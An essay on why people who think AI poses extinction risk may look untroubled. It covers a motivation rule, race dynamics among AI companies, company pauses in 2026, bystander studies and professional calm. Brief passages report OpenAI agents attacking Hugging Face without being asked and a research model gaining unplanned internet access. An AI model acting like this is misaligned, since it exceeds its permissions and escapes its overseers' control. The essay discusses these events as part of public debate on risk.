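### The 0.05 and 0.95 rule

If people ignore dangers that seem hopeless, anyone who wants them to act has a reason not to sound hopeless. *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* turns this into a rule. Its author thinks that people are tired of hearing about crises and will attend to a new one only if it is plausible, would have massive consequences, and is not inevitable. For AI, this means giving people the impression that:

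p(doom | no action) > 0.05 and p(doom | action) < 0.95

The first term is the chance of catastrophe if nobody acts, and the second is the chance if people do. The author argues that when either condition fails, people have no reason to act and would do better to turn to another crisis or enjoy the time they have left. The author finds pessimists so frustrating because, by treating the problem as virtually unsolvable, they make it less likely that anyone will try to solve it.

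The rule resembles Witte's model, with a threshold for the threat and another for efficacy. But p(doom | action) doesn't measure efficacy. It gives the danger that would remain after people acted, whereas efficacy depends on how much of the danger they would remove. The expected number of lives saved is:

8 billion × (p(doom | no action) − p(doom | action))

Some invented cases show how badly the rule can go wrong:

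| Chance of doom without action | With action | Passes the rule? | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 | No | 240 million |
| 0.06 | 0.05 | Yes | 80 million |
| 0.04 | 0 | No | 320 million |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | Yes | None |

Reducing the risk from 99% to 96% fails the rule but saves three times as many lives as reducing it from 6% to 5%, which passes. Eliminating a 4% risk also fails. In the last row, action achieves nothing, yet people following the rule would still pay attention. The numbers in that row come from a commenter on the essay, who put the chance of avoiding doom at about 15%, "action or no action." The commenter thought some action was possible but didn't know what it would be or who would take it.

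For most problems, the rule would be a sensible way to save time, because it excludes only cases in which people could make a fairly small difference to the probability. If the risk without action is at most 0.05, action can't reduce it by more than five percentage points. The same is true if the risk with action is at least 0.95, because the risk without action can't be above 1. But reducing the risk of extinction by five percentage points would save, on average, 400 million lives.

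The essay contains better reasoning than its rule. Its author writes that even a 1% chance of a dead Earth would justify treating the threat to nature as a crisis, although 1% is below the threshold. The author ends by saying that raising the chance of a flourishing future by a fraction of a percent would be worth trillions of lives in expectation, and that there is no better deal. A pessimist who expects to reduce the risk from 0.99 to 0.96 could accept this argument too.

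The rule makes more sense as a prediction about people than as advice about what is worth doing. Many people would probably hear "from 99% to 96%" and conclude that the cause is lost. But the same change quadruples the chance of survival, from 1% to 4%. That description is just as accurate and probably sounds much less like a reason to give up.

### What pessimists reply

Pessimists object that an estimate has to be true before anyone considers whether it is motivating. One commenter on *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* wrote that "Reality does not owe us a reason for optimism," and thought that people hopeful about a particular approach usually haven't seen the arguments against it. The essay asks pessimists only to avoid exaggerating while remaining truthful. But someone who sincerely puts the risk at 97% whatever people do can't follow the rule against exaggerating without misleading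 people.

Other commenters argued that pessimism is useful because it directs effort. They distinguished actions that feel helpful from actions that might work, and said the chance of doom may be very different depending on which people choose. Persuading a researcher to abandon a hopeless approach frees them to try a better one. The essay recommends a "shotgun approach," in which people work on politics, regulation, mathematics and much else at the same time. One commenter replied that a shotgun may do if the problem is five times as hard as we might hope, but that if it is 100,000 times as hard, people will eventually need a laser. The commenter acknowledged that pessimists can be overconfident, discard useful ideas too early and discourage a few researchers so much that they quit.

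A third view was that an action can be worth taking even if it doesn't solve the problem. Pressure on AI companies might not make AI safe, but it could slightly reduce research funding and slightly increase attention to risk. Someone else pointed out that pressure might slow only the companies that care about public opinion, which could also be the more careful ones. Even a small step could therefore make matters worse, so it needs some checking.

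One commenter compared the pessimist's situation to one in which everyone knows a climate disaster will begin in a week and kill hundreds of millions of people. Some of those people can still be saved, but the time to prevent the disaster was 20 years ago. A person in this position would still have every reason to help, but would also feel regret, and might look resigned beside people who had just heard the news and were full of plans.

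Pessimism needn't produce apathy, and the clearest evidence comes from pessimists. Soares and Bourgon expect the worst if companies continue, but they think governments could prevent it, and they spend their working lives trying to make that happen.

### Unsolved problems

"Inevitable" and "unsolved" are easy to confuse because in both cases nobody can say how to prevent the catastrophe. No method will ever prevent an inevitable catastrophe, but an unsolved problem is one for which nobody has found a method yet, which is a reason to look for one. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years, and its difficulty attracted mathematicians.

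Unsolved problems don't always attract effort, though. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed tended to rate alignment as harder than other problems but not as more valuable to work on. They may be used to open problems. Every field has dozens, and a scientist who became distressed about each one could hardly work. Researchers who see alignment as another open problem may feel the usual professional interest and patience about it.

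That mood would be reasonable if the problem could wait. A mathematician who fails to prove a theorem can leave it for the next generation. According to the researchers Muehlhauser described, there may be no next generation unless somebody solves alignment in the next few decades. Calling alignment an open problem is accurate, but can make people forget the deadline.

If the danger is unsolved but solvable, we might expect people who worry about it to be excited by any new idea. Another reader of Muehlhauser's post had looked for this excitement and almost never seen it. When someone proposed a way to make AI safe, worried people usually became uneasy and defensive or changed the subject. Sometimes they pointed out a flaw in a tone that sounded like a rebuke. The reader concluded that many people in AI safety don't, at some level, want the problem solved, because they have built their identity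 around its being extremely difficult.

People who think a danger is unsolvable should still want to hear about a possible solution, just as someone whose child is ill should want to hear about a new treatment. If they don't, that is also a missing mood. Another possible explanation, based on Witte's model, is that people who have calmed themselves by giving up may not welcome a hope that would bring back their fear.

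A more ordinary explanation is that people tire of hearing the same suggestions. The parents of a child who has been ill for years have heard about many miracle cures, and they may be short with the next person who recommends one. *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* lists about 20 suggestions that optimists make, such as raising an AI like a baby, pulling the plug, or fitting a giant red stop button. A safety researcher who has heard all of these many times will react wearily to a new version. Among people who work on security, looking for the flaw in a proposal is also a normal way to take it seriously.

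A better test would use proposals that the researcher hasn't heard before, from someone they respect. If the researcher asks questions and wants to see the details, we can't infer from their impatience with the red button whether they want a solution. If they are just as defensive, the reader's suspicion becomes more plausible.

### The comparison with ageing

Nearly everyone believes that they will grow old and die if nothing else kills them first, yet most people are calm about it most of the time. People rarely take this calm as a sign of disbelief. Ageing therefore shows that people can fully accept a danger and still be calm about it.

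Some people think this calm is a mistake. In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a dragon that demands thousands of people to eat every day. After centuries of failed attempts to kill it, people organize their society around feeding it. They build railways to deliver the victims, and wise men explain that being eaten gives life its meaning. When engineers propose a missile that could pierce the dragon's scales, they have to argue with people who have come to see the dragon as part of the natural order. The missile kills the dragon, and the king is overcome with regret that his people didn't start sooner, when they could have saved more lives.

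Aubrey de Grey, a researcher who wants to cure ageing, estimates that it kills about 100,000 people a day. He calls people's acceptance of ageing the "pro-aging trance." He thinks it began as a sensible way to cope, since people who can't prevent something horrible may as well persuade themselves that it isn't so bad and get on with their lives. In his view, the trance became harmful when medicine began to offer a chance of doing something about ageing, because it keeps people from supporting the research.

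Bostrom and de Grey describe the process that Kay and colleagues studied, in which people come to approve of what they expect. Bostrom and de Grey's argument depends on whether a cure for ageing is possible. For most of history, people who accepted ageing were right that they couldn't stop it, and worrying would have gained them nothing. The fable makes the case for action look easy because the reader learns that the missile works.

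Others reply that accepting death is reasonable in itself. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would eventually become unbearably tedious. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post said that many people think the world ends for them when they die, yet hardly any of them think about research on ageing. The commenter considered this sensible, arguing that it may be worth trying to reduce your chance of dying by the fraction of a percent you might manage, but that if you spend your life worrying about death, you lose the life you were trying to save. The commenter thought the same applied to AI, even at a 99.9% risk.

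This is a good argument against constant worry, but it doesn't justify doing nothing, and the commenter didn't claim that it did. A person can also accept their own death without accepting human extinction. People who have made peace with dying often take comfort in their children, or in work that others will continue. Extinction would take away both comforts by killing the children and leaving no one to continue the work.

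The comparison with ageing still weakens the argument that a "missing mood" is a sign of insincerity, because people can be certain of something terrible, understand it fully, and look untroubled for decades. But they have had their whole lives to get used to ageing, everyone around them faces it too, and it usually comes late. Someone who expects AI to kill their family within ten years lacks these reasons for calm, except perhaps the company of others who expect the same.

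### Thinking it is too late for the climate

Believing that humanity is doomed doesn't reliably make people calm. In a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, published in 2021 by Caroline Hickman and colleagues, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change and 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. At least 15% must therefore have given both answers.

Some of them may have used "doomed" loosely, to mean that things look very bad. Even so, they don't seem to have managed their fear by not thinking about the subject. They fit Aristotle's claim that terrible things are worse when we can't do anything about them better than his claim that fear requires some hope of escape.

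Fatalism seems more clearly connected with action. In *Unstoppable climate change?* (2019), a cross-country comparison, Adam Mayer and E. Keith Smith reported that people who thought climate change was unstoppable were less likely to change their own behavior or to be willing to pay to reduce it. This agrees with the experiments on frightening messages, in which people did less when they were not assured that a response would work.

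Not wanting to act could also lead people to fatalism, because "it's too late" is a convenient belief for someone who doesn't want to give up their car. Learning that action would still help should relieve someone who had truly lost hope, whereas someone using fatalism as an excuse should quickly find another.

The kind of doubt people have also matters. In a 2019 study of hope and doubt among Americans by Jennifer Marlon and colleagues, people who doubted that humanity would do enough about climate change were *more* likely to support climate policies and to be politically active. People who doubted that humans could do anything about it were less likely to do either. Both groups would probably sound gloomy in an interview and might give a high probability of disaster. To tell which group a worried AI researcher resembles, we would have to ask what the researcher thinks could still reduce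 the risk.

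## How AI companies reason that someone else will build it anyway

Some of the people who warn about AI also lead the companies that build it. They often explain this by saying that someone will build powerful AI even if they don't, so it had better be someone careful. This reasoning leads them to help build the technology they fear, whereas most people who feel helpless about a danger do nothing.

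Anthropic's chief executive makes this argument at length in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He recalls the "haunting question" of whether to work on AI at all. He decided that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that a careful company could lower it for the whole industry. He calls this the "Race to the Top." When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

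The argument has three premises:

1. Others will build powerful AI if we don't.
2. Holding back on our own would therefore change very little.
3. Taking part makes the outcome safer.

The first premise can be true of one company without being true of all of them together. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would carry on. But they might stop if a law required all three to, or if they could check that their rivals had stopped. People easily move from "we can't stop this alone" to the much bigger claim that nobody can stop it.

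The second premise depends on how close the competitors are. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If the leader dropped out, another company would reach the same point a few months later. But he also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field." If so, losing the leader would slow the others.

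This makes the third premise harder to defend, because a company that influences how carefully its rivals build probably also influences how fast they build. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe would be 20% without a careful company. When such a company enters, its rivals copy its safety practices, which lowers the chance by four percentage points, but the extra competition leaves less time for safety research, which raises it by five. The company could correctly say that its rivals had adopted its safety practices, even though its presence had raised the chance of catastrophe to 21%. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so we can't check which effect is larger.

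Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks this is a bad trade. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic draws other companies into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence, and that even the best current practices are woefully inadequate. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can set a good example without being in the lead.

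### Whether China would go ahead

American developers and officials who say that others will proceed often mean China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tests this argument. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from them. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that others have shown to work, and sometimes get hold of secrets. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

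Limiting the computing power that American companies use for research would shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it. On this analysis, the United States could slow down somewhat without any agreement. China would probably continue, as Bessent says, but more slowly than if it were following a faster leader.

### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace thinks that people who worry about AI accepted its inevitability too quickly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) describes a conversation she felt she had been hearing for years. Some people plan to save the world by designing a godlike, perfectly good AI, but after 15 years they decide that this is too hard. When someone suggests trying to stop people from building the dangerous kind, they dismiss the idea as delusional because it would mean coordinating a lot of people.

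She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided because of worries about safety or ethics:

- American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.
- Early researchers on recombinant DNA organized a moratorium on their own work, then adopted guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.
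- Hardly anyone tries to clone humans or edit their genes, although countries never explicitly agreed on this with one another. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies.

Small obstacles can delay a technology for years, even when nobody is trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. She also suspects that people treat temporary delays as if they were no delay at all.

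The usual reply is that coordination on AI is very unlikely. Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like new technology. Voters now look like less of an obstacle. In September 2026, 77% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they wanted companies to stop or slow down. Governments are harder to persuade. After Amodei called for a slowdown that month, Donald Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins," according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026). The Chinese response was to call the proposal a "Cold War playbook."

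Grace's examples also differ from AI in their military importance. No government feared losing a war because it lacked cloning, for instance. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and nine countries have them despite decades of effort to prevent their spread. So her list is good evidence that people can delay a valuable technology for years, but weak evidence that rival powers would give up one they consider essential to their security. A delay would still be useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that Trump rejected, Amodei writes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

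A low chance of success is also a poor reason not to seek an agreement. If a serious attempt had a 5% chance of success, and success would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, the attempt would save 20 million lives on average. Someone who thinks the attempt isn't worth making needs to show that it would do harm, for example by slowing only the most careful companies.

### How the belief can make itself true

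If each company builds because it expects the other to, both can end up in a race that neither wanted. Grace shows how with a game between two players, whom we can think of as companies. Each starts with ten units of value and gives up one of them if it builds AI. If either company builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. Otherwise, a company that built alone takes the other's ten units.

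The expected result of building alone is −1 + (0.5 × −10) + (0.5 × 10) = −1. Working out the other cases in the same way gives these results for your company:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

You do best to copy your rival, but you have to guess what your rival will do. If *q* is the probability that your rival builds, your expected results are:

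- Holding back: −10*q*
- Building: −1 − 5*q*

Building is better whenever *q* is above 20%. Suppose each company thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will build. Each expects −2.5 from building and −3 from holding back, so both build. Each ends up with −6 and with proof that it was right to worry about the other. With the same payoffs, but with both putting the chance at 10%, each would have expected −1.5 from building and −1 from holding back, so neither would have built and both would have kept everything.

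The 50% risk in this example is much higher than most developers' estimates. If we change only that figure, to 10%, each company does best by building, regardless of what the other does. Both then build and get −2 each, although they would prefer that both hold back and get 0. Trusting each other more wouldn't help, and they would need an enforceable rule.

But these payoffs treat extinction as no worse than losing everything to a competitor. If each company would lose 100 units in an extinction instead of ten, then even at a 10% risk, each again does best to copy the other, and the threshold for building is still 20%.

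If AI is almost certain to cause extinction, a company should hold back even if its rival builds it, because there is nothing to win. So the more pessimistic someone is about AI, the weaker their excuse that someone else will build it.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief." He also wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable." That claim can be self-fulfilling too, because when the head of a leading company makes it in public, rivals have more reason to expect the company to build, and so more reason to build themselves.

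A promise to hold back could have the opposite effect, but only if competitors can check that it is being kept. This is one reason Amodei's proposal to have outside evaluators work inside AI companies matters.

### Reluctant builders

Caplan's standard for hawks implies that a developer who builds AI only because someone else will build it anyway should be sorry to be in the race and keep looking for a way to end it.

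This standard doesn't fully apply to Amodei, because he has other reasons to build. In November he wrote that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable," since AI has great benefits and he believes people can build it safely. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he has reason to feel sad about delay as well as danger. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it bound everyone. If he would, he is building reluctantly and we should expect sorrow. If he wouldn't, he would want to build AI even without competitors, and "someone else will build it" isn't his main reason.

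Amodei's January essay showed some of the expected mood. He wrote that the coming years would be "impossibly hard" and compared the situation to a grave threat to national security. But in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Mowshowitz complained that Amodei saw a path only to "a slight moderation" of AI development and did not discuss how to prepare to slow down if that became necessary.

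Mowshowitz also quotes Harlan Stewart, who noticed that Anthropic had reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 the company said it should assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. In 2026 Amodei wrote that much stronger action would depend on better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger." Someone desperate to leave a race would probably not raise the standard of evidence for leaving it.

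Later in the year, about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 467* (2026) that the signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He describes the situation as a giant collective action problem. The statement similarly says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

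We would expect this from people who sincerely believe the argument. But they asked for the ability to slow down and didn't say that anyone should use it yet, so signing committed them to very little.

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, writing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has internalized the stakes, and that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Like Muehlhauser, he assumes people who fully took in the danger would behave differently.

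Amodei published his own call to slow down the same month. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He still thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense, because studying the weak models of 2023 to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

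Other leaders quickly agreed with Amodei. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we need to pace the frontier," according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express, 2026). Musk also endorsed the idea but thought companies were more likely to withhold new capabilities from the public than to slow their research, according to *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (Outlook India, 2026). Amodei had called substantial slowing untenable eight months earlier, but his main competitors were now at least willing to support a version of it in public.

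In remarks quoted in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes a sadder mood among people who build AI. She reports a "feeling of inevitability and helplessness" and says some of them want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. Her account is secondhand, and we don't know how many people it describes, but the mood is very close to the one Caplan's test calls for.

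### What the companies have done

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. He proposed that the law require all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

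The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated how much time these measures would gain (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model for their own estimates for superintelligence, so the two sets of figures aren't independent.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
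|---|---|
| Starting pretraining six weeks later | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait after every new model | 126 days for superintelligence |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. The delays are short mainly because research continues in the meantime. During a waiting period, for example, the company can still use its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Anthropic chose a mild kind of restraint, so the estimates don't show that restraint by one company is futile. None of these measures would gain the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

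Before the November announcement, the mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, when the driver should stop. After the announcement, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) doubts that Anthropic's delay in training tells us much about its motives. Only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to start, and outsiders won't see when it does. Its stock market listing documents had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and its products came out as usual. The article accepts that the company moved the date, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement,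 but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is hard to interpret.

A company that warned about AI only for publicity could easily accept a delay like this. But a company that sincerely believed the argument might not delay any longer, since it would think that doing so mostly helped its competitors. The delay is therefore weak evidence for either view. Anthropic probably gave up more earlier, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei said that this likely lost the company much of a lead of several months.

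In August, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. From September 20 to October 1, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI describes the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Both pauses followed a specific failure, so they are better evidence that OpenAI responds to accidents than that it feels the larger danger. But they show that a leading company can pause some work for a week or two and stay competitive.

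A company's lobbying is a better test of its sincerity than whether it pauses. If it won't slow down alone because competitors would overtake it, it has good reason to want a law that slows them all. Amodei passes this test fairly well. He wants mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous training and releases, and he opposes most limits on stricter state laws. OpenAI's record is more mixed. Altman agreed to let in outside evaluators, but Axios reports that the New York politician Alex Bores pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require.

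A sincere believer in the argument could also try much harder to reach an agreement with China before assuming it will refuse. Lifland, who also takes the Chinese threat seriously, recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

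### Staff who stay and staff who leave

Employees can also argue that if a safety-minded researcher quits, the company will hire someone who may care less about safety. On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged such researchers to quit anyway, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

The argument that someone else will build it anyway is reasonable for one researcher who is easy to replace and has some influence over what the company does, but it is weaker for a large group. If 100 safety researchers each stay because one departure would change nothing, they may never find out what 100 departures would have done. The companies face much the same problem, but talking to colleagues is much easier than negotiating with China.

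Staying at an AI company is not good evidence that someone doubts the danger. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over the risk of extinction, while Evan Hubinger publicly agreed about the risk and stayed. Hubinger said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Coxon and Hubinger seem to disagree mainly about whether working there helps.

We could learn more by asking people who stay what would make them leave. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe building AI safely was impossible. Mowshowitz found no explanation of how Amodei expects to notice if it is impossible.

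## How colleagues and neighbours set the level of concern

A researcher at an AI company spends the working day among people who have heard the same forecasts and look untroubled. These colleagues could make the researcher look calm in two ways. The researcher may still be frightened but hide it to avoid seeming foolish, or may actually become calmer after concluding from the colleagues' manner that there is less to fear.

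### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment on how people respond to a possible emergency when others are present. They asked students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a vent in the wall. They watched through a one-way mirror for up to six minutes to see whether anyone would report it.

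| Who was in the room | Sessions | Sessions in which someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 | 75% |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 10% |
| Three students | 8 | 38% |

If three students each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and ignored one another, someone would report it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups. Nine of the ten students who sat with the actors stayed until the end and kept working on their questionnaires, coughing and waving the fumes away from their faces.

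When Latané and Darley questioned the students afterwards, those who hadn't reported the smoke said they had decided that it wasn't a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapor from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" that would make them answer honestly. If we believe them, they had found a harmless explanation rather than hidden their fear, and the calm of the others presumably made it easier to accept. But they may have thought of these explanations later, because it is embarrassing to admit that politeness kept you in a room you thought might be on fire.

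*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) later combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and confirmed that people help less when others are present, by 0.35 standard deviations on average. The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies, probably because people recognize these faster. It was also smaller when the bystanders knew one another, and when they were ordinary participants rather than actors told to do nothing.

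Street-camera footage is more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied recordings of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. In 91% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim, and this was more likely when more people were present. But on average, only about four of the 16 bystanders present did anything. A crowd can be more likely to include someone who acts even if each person in it is less likely to act than someone alone.

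Other people's reluctance to act matters more at an AI company than in a fight, because one helper may be enough to stop a fight, while one employee who speaks up can't stop the company. AI is also more like the smoke than the fight, because informed people disagree about whether there is an emergency. But colleagues know each other, which should make them less inhibited than strangers in a waiting room.

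### Worrying in private

Psychologists call it *pluralistic ignorance* when most members of a group privately feel one way but wrongly believe that most of the others feel differently. Each person hides the feeling to fit in, and the others take that behavior as further evidence that they are alone.

In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller showed that Princeton students misjudged how comfortable their peers were with drinking. According to the summary in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), they asked 132 students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable the average student was. The students rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student, which can't be true of students in general. In another study, 94 students gave their opinion of a ban on beer kegs. Those who believed their opinion differed from other students' were less willing to take action about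 the ban and felt more alienated from the university.

People make a similar mistake about climate change. Peter Andre and colleagues reported in 2024 that 69% of nearly 130,000 people surveyed in 125 countries said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, respondents guessed that only 43% of people in their country would. The error seems to follow a regular pattern. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that AI models could predict such guesses from facts about each country. The researchers told the models not to use any survey results they had memorized, but nobody can be sure the models followed that instruction.

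Vanity may explain some of the 26-point difference. People can easily tell a pollster they would give 1% of their income, and they tend to think they are more generous than their neighbours. If many of the 69% would not pay, the guess of 43% could be closer to the truth than it looks. When asked about worry, people may likewise claim more concern about a grave danger than they feel.

People also tend to assume that others share their views, and this can happen alongside pluralistic ignorance. Suppose 60% of a laboratory's staff are worried about extinction. The worried staff might guess that 40% of their colleagues are worried, and the calm staff might guess 20%. Both groups underestimate the concern, but the worried staff come closer.

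Beliefs about public opinion can also lag years behind it, especially if opinion has changed recently and laws don't yet reflect the change. This could easily be happening with AI. Quinnipiac's September poll found that most Americans were concerned about human survival, but someone judging by conversations on the train would probably guess a much lower figure. Pollsters could check by asking respondents what share of other Americans they think are concerned.

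Pluralistic ignorance can explain why worried people look calm, but only if they are in fact worried. If most researchers in a laboratory are privately untroubled, a worried colleague who believes that few others share the worry is correct.

### Waiting for a fire alarm

Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), applied the smoke experiment to AI. He argued that smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, because most alarms are false. People still leave when the alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for walking out. In his view, people who hesitate at the sight of smoke are held back by worry about what others think, but they mistake that worry for doubt that there is a fire.

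This doesn't match what Latané and Darley's students said about themselves, although Yudkowsky could reply that people misunderstand their own motives. One reader of the essay suggested instead that people obey fire alarms because they have practiced doing so since childhood. Another said they normally ignore fire alarms and feel even more hesitant when one rings than when there is smoke.

Yudkowsky predicted that nothing would serve as the alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Whenever AI does something impressive, people can say that the task was easier than it looked, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. People who wait for a clear sign before working on safety will therefore wait too long. He applied Caplan's phrase "missing mood" to people who are casual about having nothing useful to do yet. If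 we knew that aliens would land in 30 years, he argued, anyone who couldn't think of a way to prepare ought to be alarmed by their lack of ideas.

Yudkowsky also thought that experts' confidence was partly a performance. At one conference, a panel of well-known AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively, and one of the answers was emptying a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. He concluded that the panel had been saying what sober scientists are supposed to say, without having any model of future progress. But someone can be sure that AGI is far off without knowing which tasks AI will still fail at in two years, just as a builder can be sure that a house will take more than a year without knowing which wall will be unfinished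 in March. The silence is better evidence that the question was hard, and perhaps that nobody wanted to be wrong on the record.

The events of 2026 test his prediction. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes a fire alarm, which would be a widely agreed sign that AGI is near, from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. Its example of a possible fire alarm is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, but this did not lead to wide agreement that AGI was near. By this definition, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a warning shot.

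Still, a warning shot could make it socially safe to react, as an alarm does, and to some extent the attack did. Amodei cited it as one reason for calling for a slowdown, and the heads of rival companies soon backed the idea in public. When about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the statement on pacing AI development, a worried engineer could see that senior people at several companies, sometimes including their own chief scientist, were worried too, which made the concern less embarrassing.

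But people who hear a fire alarm also know that they should leave the building. After the summer of 2026, there was no such agreement about what to do about AI. The American president rejected a slowdown, the companies kept building, and voters still ranked the economy first. Yudkowsky had allowed that near the end people might feel free to say AGI was close while others still objected, so the events of that autumn fit his prediction. But almost anything short of unanimity would have fit it, so the prediction is hard to prove wrong.

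### Calm as a professional habit

People in some professions learn to discuss terrible things calmly. In 1984 Carol Cohn, a college teacher, attended a two-week summer workshop on nuclear weapons. She then stayed for a year at a university center to learn how the civilian experts who planned how to deter or fight a nuclear war could think as they did. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Cohn (1987) reports that they discussed nuclear war with no apparent horror or urgency. She also liked many of them and found them funny, decent and concerned.

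They called the deaths of civilians "collateral damage" and the bombing of cities "countervalue attacks." Cohn came to think that their theories, as well as their words, left people out. One analyst had argued that a country that struck first would end up worse off than the country it attacked, because it takes about two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo and the attacker would have fewer missiles left. The analyst was counting only missiles, although the other country would just have suffered perhaps a thousand nuclear explosions.

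As Cohn learned to talk like the experts, she became less frightened of nuclear war. The acronyms were fun to say, and mastering them made her feel in control. The experts also spoke from the position of people using the weapons, never of their victims. She could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking about the people they would burn.

Cohn's fear of nuclear war faded, though she still thought it about as likely and as terrible as before. Her experience is good evidence that someone can be calm about a danger and still mean what they say about it. But it was one person's experience, and she measured nothing. People get used to most subjects they discuss every day, and Cohn couldn't tell how much of the change came from the vocabulary and how much from repetition.

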